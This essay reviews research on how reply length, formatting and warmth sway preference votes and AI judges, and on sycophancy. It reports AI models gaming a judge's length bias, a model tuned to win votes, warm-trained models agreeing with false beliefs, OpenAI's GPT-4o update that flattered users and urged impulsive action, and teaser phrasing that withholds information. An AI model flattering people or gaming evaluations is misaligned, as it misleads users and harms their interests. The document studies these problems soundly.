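When people vote between two replies, they tend to pick the longer and more heavily formatted one, even if they asked the question themselves. These votes don't show that people want long replies all day, because each vote concerns a single reply that the voter may not finish, whereas someone who uses a chat model for work reads many replies in its style. Studies of readers and complaints from users provide some of the missing evidence, although both have weaknesses too.

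### Taking length out of a win rate

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate a preference for good answers from a preference for long ones. AlpacaEval is an automatic test with 805 instructions, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Dubois and colleagues asked what that rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

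They fitted a logistic regression, which adds up several influences on a verdict and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{|y_m|-|y_b|}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $|y_m|$ and $|y_b|$ are the lengths of their answers. The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the tested model's lead in general strength. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\phi$ sets how much length matters. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is $3s$ longer than its rival gets hardly more credit than one that is $2s$ longer. Setting the length term to zero gives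 the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, so its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\phi$ is 0.4, length contributes 0.4 × tanh(1), or about 0.30, which is about three-quarters of the model's lead. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to answer either with as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible without omitting necessary information.

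| | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, ordinary win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate was nearly three times as high when it was told to be detailed as when it was told to be concise. Using a regression to correct for length removed almost all of the reward for verbosity, but concise answers still did worse than standard ones. The concise answers may have lacked something the judge valued, or the regression may have removed only part of the effect of length.

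The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places in the rankings, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places. The biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think that some of these models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, since their developers could use AlpacaEval as a target.

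The correction also allowed a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the regression attributes their losses to shortness and then removes that effect. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

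Correcting the ranking raised its rank correlation with human votes on a public website from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If the improvement is real, GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more strongly than the human voters did, which fits what Saito and colleagues found about GPT-4. The human voters could still have favoured long answers to some extent.

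### Style control on human votes

The website was Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor sends a message to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. Arena ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a score based on its wins and losses.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to that formula:

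$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_{\text{length}}\, z_{\text{length}} + \dots\big), \qquad z_{\text{length}} = \frac{|A|-|B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths of their replies in tokens. The dots stand for similar terms that compare the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Dividing the length difference by the total length makes it proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for 0.33 when the replies have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

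With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

A style-controlled ranking is designed to remove the effect of style, including length, so it doesn't show whether people prefer long replies. That preference is reflected in $\gamma$, the weight that the regression gives to style. But $\gamma$ doesn't measure only a taste for length, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a worked explanation may make an answer both longer and better. The regression can then attribute votes to length that people cast because of the explanation, and the corrected ranking penalizes a model for being helpful.

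### Voting in the middle of a conversation

Raters in most preference datasets judge replies to other people's questions, but the voters in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) were having their own conversations. Scale AI, which supplies training data, ran a chat app that sometimes showed users two replies to their latest message, one from the model they were already talking to and one from a rival model, with both names hidden.

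Longer replies still won more often. A reply that was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are extreme cases, however, because at least one reply in such a pair must exceed 2,000 tokens, more than three times the median in *ThoughtTrace*. People probably get replies of that size mostly when they ask for something substantial, so the figures are little evidence of whether someone who asks who wrote *1984* wants two words or ten.

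Scale AI used its own version of style control, which also adjusted for loading time. Models that it couldn't clearly separate share a rank.

| | No controls | Length only | Formatting only | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Both Gemini models wrote long replies and did worse when Scale AI adjusted for length. OpenAI's o3 gained four places when Scale AI adjusted for formatting, because o3 did not consistently use Markdown and voters preferred formatted text. That preference is some evidence against plain answers. But the votes don't show how people would have received replies written in good paragraphs, which are different from replies that lack formatting where it would help.

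Users also favoured replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may see the wait as a sign of careful thought, though something else about slow models could explain the preference. Most of the prompts were conversational. The voters were not typical of the public, as their median age was 31 and 89% had a college degree.

### How Arena scores models now

Style control seems to have become Arena's normal method for chat by August 2025. According to the 26 August entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard would use the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula instead, because style affected votes differently there. The entry gives no details of the difference, but it suggests that no single figure for people's preferences about length applies to every kind of question.

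In March 2026 Arena also began converting 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and votes from these comparisons have counted towards the rankings since 12 May. The comparisons include earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder.

These mid-conversation votes had two new biases, which Arena now corrects with extra terms in the formula. The reply on the left had an advantage, and so did any model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. The second bias may exist because people like a conversation to continue in the same manner, or because models work better with text from a related model.

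Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard has ranked models on longer tasks by users' actions as well as their votes. These actions include downloading a file, expressing disapproval and trying again. The leaderboard covers work that models do with tools, so it doesn't directly show what people want from a reply to an everyday question.

### A model tuned for voters

Meta's release of its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is an unusually clear example of a developer aiming for votes on LMArena. The announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that was not the version people could download.

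The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) covered the dispute over Llama 4's ranking on LMArena. The experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences, and LMArena then changed its rules. Meta said in its defence that it experimented with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta had not said there that the result didn't apply to the freely available model.

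Voters preferred the experimental version, and its score accurately reflected that. But the score was a misleading guide to the model that developers would get, and possibly to what they would want from it.

The size of the drop also shows a limit of style control. Adjusting for length and formatting moved the experimental version down only three places, but the standard version was another 27 places below that. The two may have differed in substance, or voters may have responded to other features of style, such as tone. The Decoder points out that the differences in score between neighbouring models were often tiny, so the number of places exaggerates the gap. The same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* described a version of style control that also counted emoji and rated how positive or negative each reply was.

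### What longer answers do for readers

A vote records which reply someone chose, but not whether they understood it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals check GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning problems. Each answer gave a short analysis followed by a yes or no. In seven of them, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning intact. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length.

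| Participants who judged the answer correctly | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was wrong | 24.5% | 54.2% | 30.7% |
| When the model was right | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |

These are estimates from a statistical model. Participants noticed the wrong conclusions most often in answers of medium length. A very short answer may give the reader too little to check, while in a longer one the reader may miss the point where the conclusion stops following from the reasoning.

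The evidence for a best length is weak. Each problem came with only one answer, so the length groups also contained different problems. With seven wrong answers spread over three groups, one unusually easy problem could have produced the peak. The margins of error are also wide, from 36% to 71% for the medium-length wrong answers and from 17% to 49% for the long ones. "Long" meant at most 150 words, much less than a typical chat reply.

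Teaching is a more natural setting for testing whether explanations work. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how students responded to an AI tutor's replies. Each extra 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. A 20% drop in odds would lower a 60% chance of showing understanding to about 55%.

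The researchers didn't deliberately vary the length of the tutor's replies, and a badly confused student may both receive a longer explanation and be less likely to understand it. The more useful result is that concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after they accounted for length. A worked example that adds 50 words may therefore help a student, even if 50 words of general commentary would be a hindrance.

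Short text doesn't always save much time either. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with shorter versions written by language models. The average predicted reading time fell only from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds, because the predicted time per word rose slightly, from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds. These times come from a model of reading, not from measurements of readers, and the differences are small. Still, they fit the common experience of having to decode a very compressed summary. A reply full of abbreviations, like the ones OpenAI warned developers about with GPT-6.2 Astra, may be short but slow to read.

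None of these studies measured satisfaction. Hu and colleagues asked human raters which version of an answer they preferred, and only 11% chose the concise one. How much people like an explanation may well differ from how much it helps them.

### Different people, different lengths

If a long reply beats a short one in 60% of votes, everyone may mildly prefer the long reply and pick it 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always want the long reply and the other 40% always want the short one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the long reply the same lead, 0.41, in both cases. The difference matters to a developer because, in the second case, a long default annoys the same 40% of users every time they ask something, and a simple length setting could satisfy everybody.

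A developer would need many votes from each person to tell these cases apart. Scale AI's data would be hard to use for this, because about 60% of its participants made three or fewer comparisons.

In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat preferred length as a personal trait and test whether models adapt to it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet create 50 fictional users, each with a personality of 35 facets and a conversational style of nine parts, including formality, directness (how blunt the user is), preferred response length and liking for structure. Claude then played each user in ten five-turn conversations and scored the tested model's replies from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities. The tested model had to infer the user's tastes from the conversations alone.

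| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length suits the user | 3.49 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 2.31 |
| Depth suits the user's knowledge | 4.40 | 3.93 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Formality matches the user's | 4.04 | 3.81 | 3.34 | 2.45 |
| Average of all seven qualities | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.67 | 2.87 |

GPT-5 had the highest average but scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4 for judging length. Rahman and colleagues read its replies and found that many were long and comprehensive, which pleased users who wanted depth and displeased those who wanted a quick exchange. Its margin of error was about 0.31 for length but only 0.10 for depth, so its length scores must have varied much more from one user to the next, as one would expect if it tended to write long replies whatever the user wanted.

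No model improved meaningfully over ten conversations with the same user. Scores rose over the first three and then fell. Remembering more facts about users didn't ensure a higher score either, since Qwen3 correctly recalled more than DeepSeek R1 but scored lower. Having the model write a short summary of the user's preferences and update it after each turn raised GPT-5's average from 3.94 to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, but didn't help the other models.

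The test's 50 users were simulated. Rahman and colleagues assigned each user's tastes and checked the scores by reading five users' conversations. *LikeBench* therefore shows how models perform if people differ in this way, but gives no evidence about how much people's tastes do differ.

It is also hard to guess a person's taste in answers from their character. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants remember how people like to interact, predicts that people who enjoy thinking hard will prefer detailed replies. But an older study it describes, on a music recommender, suggests the opposite. An optional chart explaining each recommendation made people who enjoy thinking hard less sure of their playlists, and some of them called the explanations unnecessary. The chart made people who don't much enjoy thinking hard surer of theirs. People who like to think may want fewer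 explanations because they would rather work things out themselves.

If tastes vary and models can't reliably guess them, one clear advantage of a short default is that the user can ask for more. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) argues for such a default mainly to save energy, and says it suits factual questions better than creative writing or important decisions. Asking for more works when people know what is missing. Someone who gets a two-line summary of a film can ask how it ends, but the cyclist who might have gone swimming had no reason to ask about rip currents.

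### Why complaints can contradict votes

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and some users complained that it was cold and curt. That autumn, Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* reported that people had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and had "openly rebelled" when it changed. OpenAI responded with the warmer GPT-5.1 and a larger choice of tones. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, wrote that with more than 800 million users, ChatGPT was "well past the point of one-size-fits-all". The company also kept GPT-5 available to paying subscribers for three months so they could compare the two models and adjust.

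Yet on 20 September 2025, only weeks after the complaints, GPT-5 Chat was first in Scale AI's ranking of human votes. It would have tied for second without style controls, so its high rank didn't depend on them.

Both results can be right. The people who complained were comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the previous default, which they were used to. Scale AI's ranking didn't include GPT-4o among its 13 entries, so no voter there chose between the two. Voters also didn't know which model had written which reply, whereas ChatGPT's users knew that a familiar model was gone.

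A chatbot's manner may matter more over weeks of use than in a single reply. A curt answer to one spreadsheet question can look efficient, but someone who talks to the model every evening may take the same curtness as a change in how it treats them. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes two older findings that suggest caution about judging a chatbot's manner without using it. In one, people who read a chatbot's conversation found it more caring when it expressed sympathy, but people who used it live showed no overall difference. In the other, people who saw screenshots of a chatbot asking for someone's medical history found a formal style more appropriate, but in live use the only difference was that the casual style felt warmer.

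Reading time can create the opposite mismatch, in which people vote for longer replies but complain about their length in daily use. Suppose a voter compares replies of 150 and 450 words. The voter can see from the headings that the longer one covers more, and choose it without reading every line. Someone who has to use the answer must read it, or at least search it. At 240 words a minute, the extra 300 words take 75 seconds to read, or 25 minutes a day for a person who asks 20 questions. The vote reflects the benefit of the extra material but hardly any of the time needed to read it.

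Complaints are a poor measure of how common a feeling is, because people who like a change, or don't notice it, have little reason to write. If one in every 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users had complained about GPT-5, that would have been 80,000 people, enough to fill a forum for weeks without showing what the other users thought. Complaints also don't point to one ideal length. In 2025 users objected that a model was curt, and in 2026 OpenAI was trimming caveats and long, bullet-heavy replies that it said people found frustrating.

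Complaints show why people dislike a reply and give some idea of how strongly. In a comparison between two replies, a person with a slight preference and a person about to cancel a subscription each get one vote. When users call a reply "cold", a developer can also learn that the remedy may be a kinder sentence rather than a longer answer, which a lost comparison wouldn't show.

A better test would randomly give some users a shorter style for several weeks and compare them with users who kept the old one. The developer could see how often each group asked for more detail, reworded a question or gave up, and whether the same people reacted badly every time. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, because their analysis of existing votes could not separate the effect of length from that of quality.

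## When does a pleasing style serve people, and when does it only please them?

Even a trial lasting several weeks would mostly record what people do, and people sometimes keep using a product that does them little good. In AI research, alignment means making a system act as people intend or in their interests. Counting the people who like a style doesn't show whether it contributes to alignment or only makes a poor answer more welcome.

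### Style as part of the help

An answer helps people only if they read and understand it. GPT-5.5 Instant's warning about rip currents did not help a cyclist who stopped reading after 100 words. A reply full of a model's own abbreviations may contain everything a client needs and still leave the client confused. Tone matters too, because someone who has just learned that a lump is malignant may stop reading a reply that opens with survival rates and miss the questions to ask the surgeon. Making answers easier to find, follow and bear is therefore alignment work, even if the facts in them stay the same.

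Enjoyment also counts, since someone who wants to chat about their week is mostly looking for a pleasant reply. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, warn that a model that is too cold may fail people who want emotional support.

This is a good argument for a style that conveys useful content or gives people company when they want it, but not for a style that people like for other reasons. For example, most people would rather hear that their business plan is sound, and a model that tells them so will please them whether or not it's true.

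### What a choice reveals

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. It separates the preferences that a training method collects, such as votes between two replies, from people's preferences about their own welfare and from their view of what is best overall. A rater who picks the more "helpful" reply is usually judging it against a standard, not reporting what would be good for the person who asked, so the vote is evidence about that standard and can mislead.

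Nor can votes alone show what is good for the voter. Researchers often assume that people choose option $c$ with a probability that depends on its value to them:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\,b\,U(c)}$$

Here $U(c)$ is the value of the option and $b$ is how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options and $b = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If someone picks a flattering reply over an honest one 73% of the time, the usual conclusion is that flattery is worth one point more to them. But the formula also gives 73% if $b$ is $-1$ and flattery is worth one point less, which would describe a person who tends to choose whatever is worse for them. Hardly anyone is like that, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showing that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out this one.

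In a milder, plausible case, the flattering reply might be half a point worse for the person, while its pleasant tone adds a point and a half to its appeal. It again leads by one point, so the votes look the same. To separate value from appeal, a developer needs evidence besides votes, such as what happened after the reply.

People's preferences also change as they learn, reflect and get used to what they have. Someone who talks to a flattering model every day may come to expect flattery, so training models to suit people's current preferences could help create the preferences that seem to justify the training.

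Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants and weighs the person's values against their immediate requests. It doesn't manipulate them, and when a choice is hard, it helps them decide without pretending to know the best option.

One objection is that somebody has to define a good assistant, and a company that overrules its users' votes may be imposing its own taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standard, which is attractive but hard to organize for a billion users. They also accept that preferences work well enough in narrow tasks. In homework, for example, people usually know how to weigh correctness against verbosity. Votes are probably a fair guide to how long an answer about freezing rice should be, but they are a worse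 guide to how a model should respond to someone about to quit their job.

### Longer explanations and unearned confidence

One way for a style to please without helping is to make an answer look more reliable than it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They used two measures. The first, calibration error, groups answers by the confidence that people gave them and compares that confidence with the share that were right:

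$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\big|$$

$N$ is the total number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, and $\text{conf}_m$ and $\text{acc}_m$ are that group's average confidence and accuracy. The second measure is the chance that a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

Suppose a reader gives each of ten answers a 90% chance of being right, and six are right, then gives each of ten more a 60% chance, and five are right. The reader's confidence is 30 points too high in the first group and 10 in the second, for an average error of 20 points. If ties count as half, the reader rates a right answer above a wrong one 55% of the time. A style that made the reader five points more confident in every answer would raise the average error to 25 points but leave the 55% unchanged, because the answers would stay in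 the same order.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but not reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest replies gave no explanation, only a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident with a short explanation than with none, and most confident with a long one. But they ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, which is no reliable difference.

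The internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time, while people reading the models' default explanations managed about 59% to 60%. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of replies whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers did better on both measures. An honest signal of doubt can therefore be very short, although Fein and colleagues found that reward models give such phrases lower scores.

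There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to better answers would naturally overrate them. Most participants also lacked the expertise to check an explanation, and a specialist might get more out of a long one. Better-calibrated trust didn't make people's own answers more accurate, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

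The wording fix may not work everywhere either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that the conditions substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The dataset affected this match more than the explanation condition did.

### Models trained to be warm

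Tone can affect what a model says as well as how much people trust it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, making them sound warmer while keeping the facts. They fine-tuned five models on these conversations: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

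| What the question included | Extra wrong answers per 100 after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| A statement that the user was sad | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test, and error rates rose by an average of 60% in relative terms. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than the average for plain questions and presumably refers to harder conditions. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

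Ordinary tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smallest model's MMLU score dropped. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm replies were 16% shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but length was not the main cause, since adjusting for it only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

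To check whether any retraining would have increased errors as much, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also increased errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

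The result depends on how warmth is defined. In their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write messages like those of someone's "closest and most supportive friend" and to validate the user's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may also start to validate beliefs, and may even invent something to agree with. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one warm model apologized for an earlier "mix-up", told the user they were right, and named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney replaced.

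### Can a model be warm without flattering?

Shi and colleagues argue that Ibrahim and colleagues were wrong to blame warmth for the loss of accuracy. They rebuilt the training set with more conversations, 15,870 in all, and added a neutral version that kept the original replies' tone, a control Ibrahim and colleagues had not used. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 on each version. On a test of common misconceptions, the neutral version lowered accuracy by 9, 9 and 3 points respectively, and the warm version lowered it by 9, 6 and 2. On general knowledge, accuracy was 4 points lower after warm training than after neutral training in two models and 9 points higher in the third.

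Much of the harm in this experiment therefore came from training on old chat logs. That doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the cold models had trained on the same kind of logs without much harm. One control kept ChatGPT's original wording while the other made every reply concise, and Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations. Training the same models on equal amounts of neutral, warm and cold text would give a clearer answer.

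They also tested a more practical idea, which is to vary the tone with the task. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples closer to the tests and had GPT-4o answer them in two ways. One version was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm where a user might be fishing for agreement, and warm only for emotional support. A test called MASK checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief:

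| Share of honest answers | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three models were more honest with matched tone than with constant warmth, although two were still less honest than at their starting point. The test has only 125 questions, so differences of less than about 0.12 could be due to chance. Sycophancy was harder to change. Matched tone reduced the share of answers in which Llama simply sided with a user who had stated an opinion, but only from 96.3% to 90.4%. None of the system prompts that Shi and colleagues tried solved the problem, including one that explicitly told the model not to be sycophantic.

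Developers have said more about the goal of warmth without flattery than about their progress toward it. In October 2025 OpenAI added examples to its Model Spec of replies that acknowledge someone's distress without reinforcing a delusion. That month it also updated GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress and to use language that "feels supportive and grounding". It said the model now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, but the announcement gave no figures. The public evidence suggests that warmth without flattery is possible in some settings, and that developers have to train and test for it separately.

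### The update that users liked

OpenAI had learned this from its own product earlier that year. It released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

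OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Say that an honest reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal, and the flattering one wins by 2 points on thumbs. If thumbs have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, flattery leads by

$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

When $w$ is 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.4 points higher than the flattering one. When $w$ is 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and RLHF can magnify that small advantage. A modest change in the weights is therefore enough to reward flattery, even if nobody decides to do so.

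Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were talking mainly about tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results, released the model, and later called that the wrong decision.

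The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the reward, and a model trained on such ratings tends to score well on them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But users also helped expose the fault, and their feedback over the first weekend partly persuaded OpenAI to act. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even if A/B results were good.

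### Are users' preferences to blame?

The GPT-4o episode seems to confirm a common explanation of sycophancy, that people reward flattery and preference training gives them more of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Tülu 3 8B was one of them:

| Tülu 3 8B | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
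|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Overly accommodating in personal advice | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as they were after it. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training text may matter more than users' taste. They point out that developers tend to gain from the extra use that flattery brings, while users bear most of the risk.

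This moves some of the responsibility to developers, but preferences may still have influenced the models indirectly. In supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 learned to imitate answers from models such as GPT-4o, which had already been through preference training, so it could have picked up their flattery without being trained on any votes itself. The open models also had no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a live product, so the study doesn't conflict with OpenAI's account of what went wrong in April 2025.

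### The unfinished reply

A style can also keep people talking without helping them. On 16 March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing. Its examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

A teaser mentions useful information but holds it back. After answering a question about freezing rice, a model might add, "There's one mistake with leftover rice that makes people ill. Want to know what it is?" The model should include the warning in its answer if it matters and otherwise leave it out, rather than make the reader send another message to get it. An offer to do further work, such as watching the forecast, is different because the model can't do the work until the user agrees.

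OpenAI hasn't said why it made the change, how the model acquired the phrases, or whether they made conversations longer. The model could have picked them up by imitating web articles, or from being rewarded for replies that people answered. The habit matters because it would look like an improvement by a common measure of success. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the results it examines in A/B tests, and a teaser that makes someone write back adds to the message count whether that person is interested or still waiting for the answer.

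### Trust and attachment

People may return to a model because they have grown fond of it, and a human-like manner probably makes that more likely. Cheng and colleagues, who measured human-like tone, noted that it is associated with social closeness and misplaced trust. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth partly as signalling trustworthiness. Human raters confirmed that their retrained models seemed warmer, but the models also made more mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how many readers would have believed the wrong answers.

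The evidence of harm to users is mostly about flattery. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which sycophantic models made people more dependent, less inclined to help others, more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. They also mention public cases that people have linked to sycophancy, including reinforced delusions and a teenager's suicide, and the lawsuits against OpenAI that followed. A lawsuit is an allegation, and such cases can't show how common the harm is. They also don't show that a friendly model that corrects its users would have the same effects.

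Attachment isn't always bad for people. A housebound person who enjoys a daily chat may be better off for it. It becomes harmful when the chat replaces friends they could have seen, or when they can't do without a product that its owner can change. When GPT-5 arrived in the summer of 2025, some people reacted strongly to losing a manner they were used to. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although some users had come to depend on it.

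OpenAI responded in October 2025 by adding a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. In August 2026 it also clarified its principles on how models should relate to teenagers. A rule against encouraging reliance is sensible, but checking it requires following people over time, because a friendly reply looks much the same whether or not the reader has anyone else to talk to.

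### Tests that could tell the difference

A developer could first measure task success, meaning what people manage to do rather than how they rate the reply. For a tutor, the developer might test students the next day without the model's help. For the bicycle question, the developer might check whether riders in each group could say what to wear and what to avoid at the beach. Success rates suit tasks with a clear outcome but are of little use for judging a chat with a lonely person.

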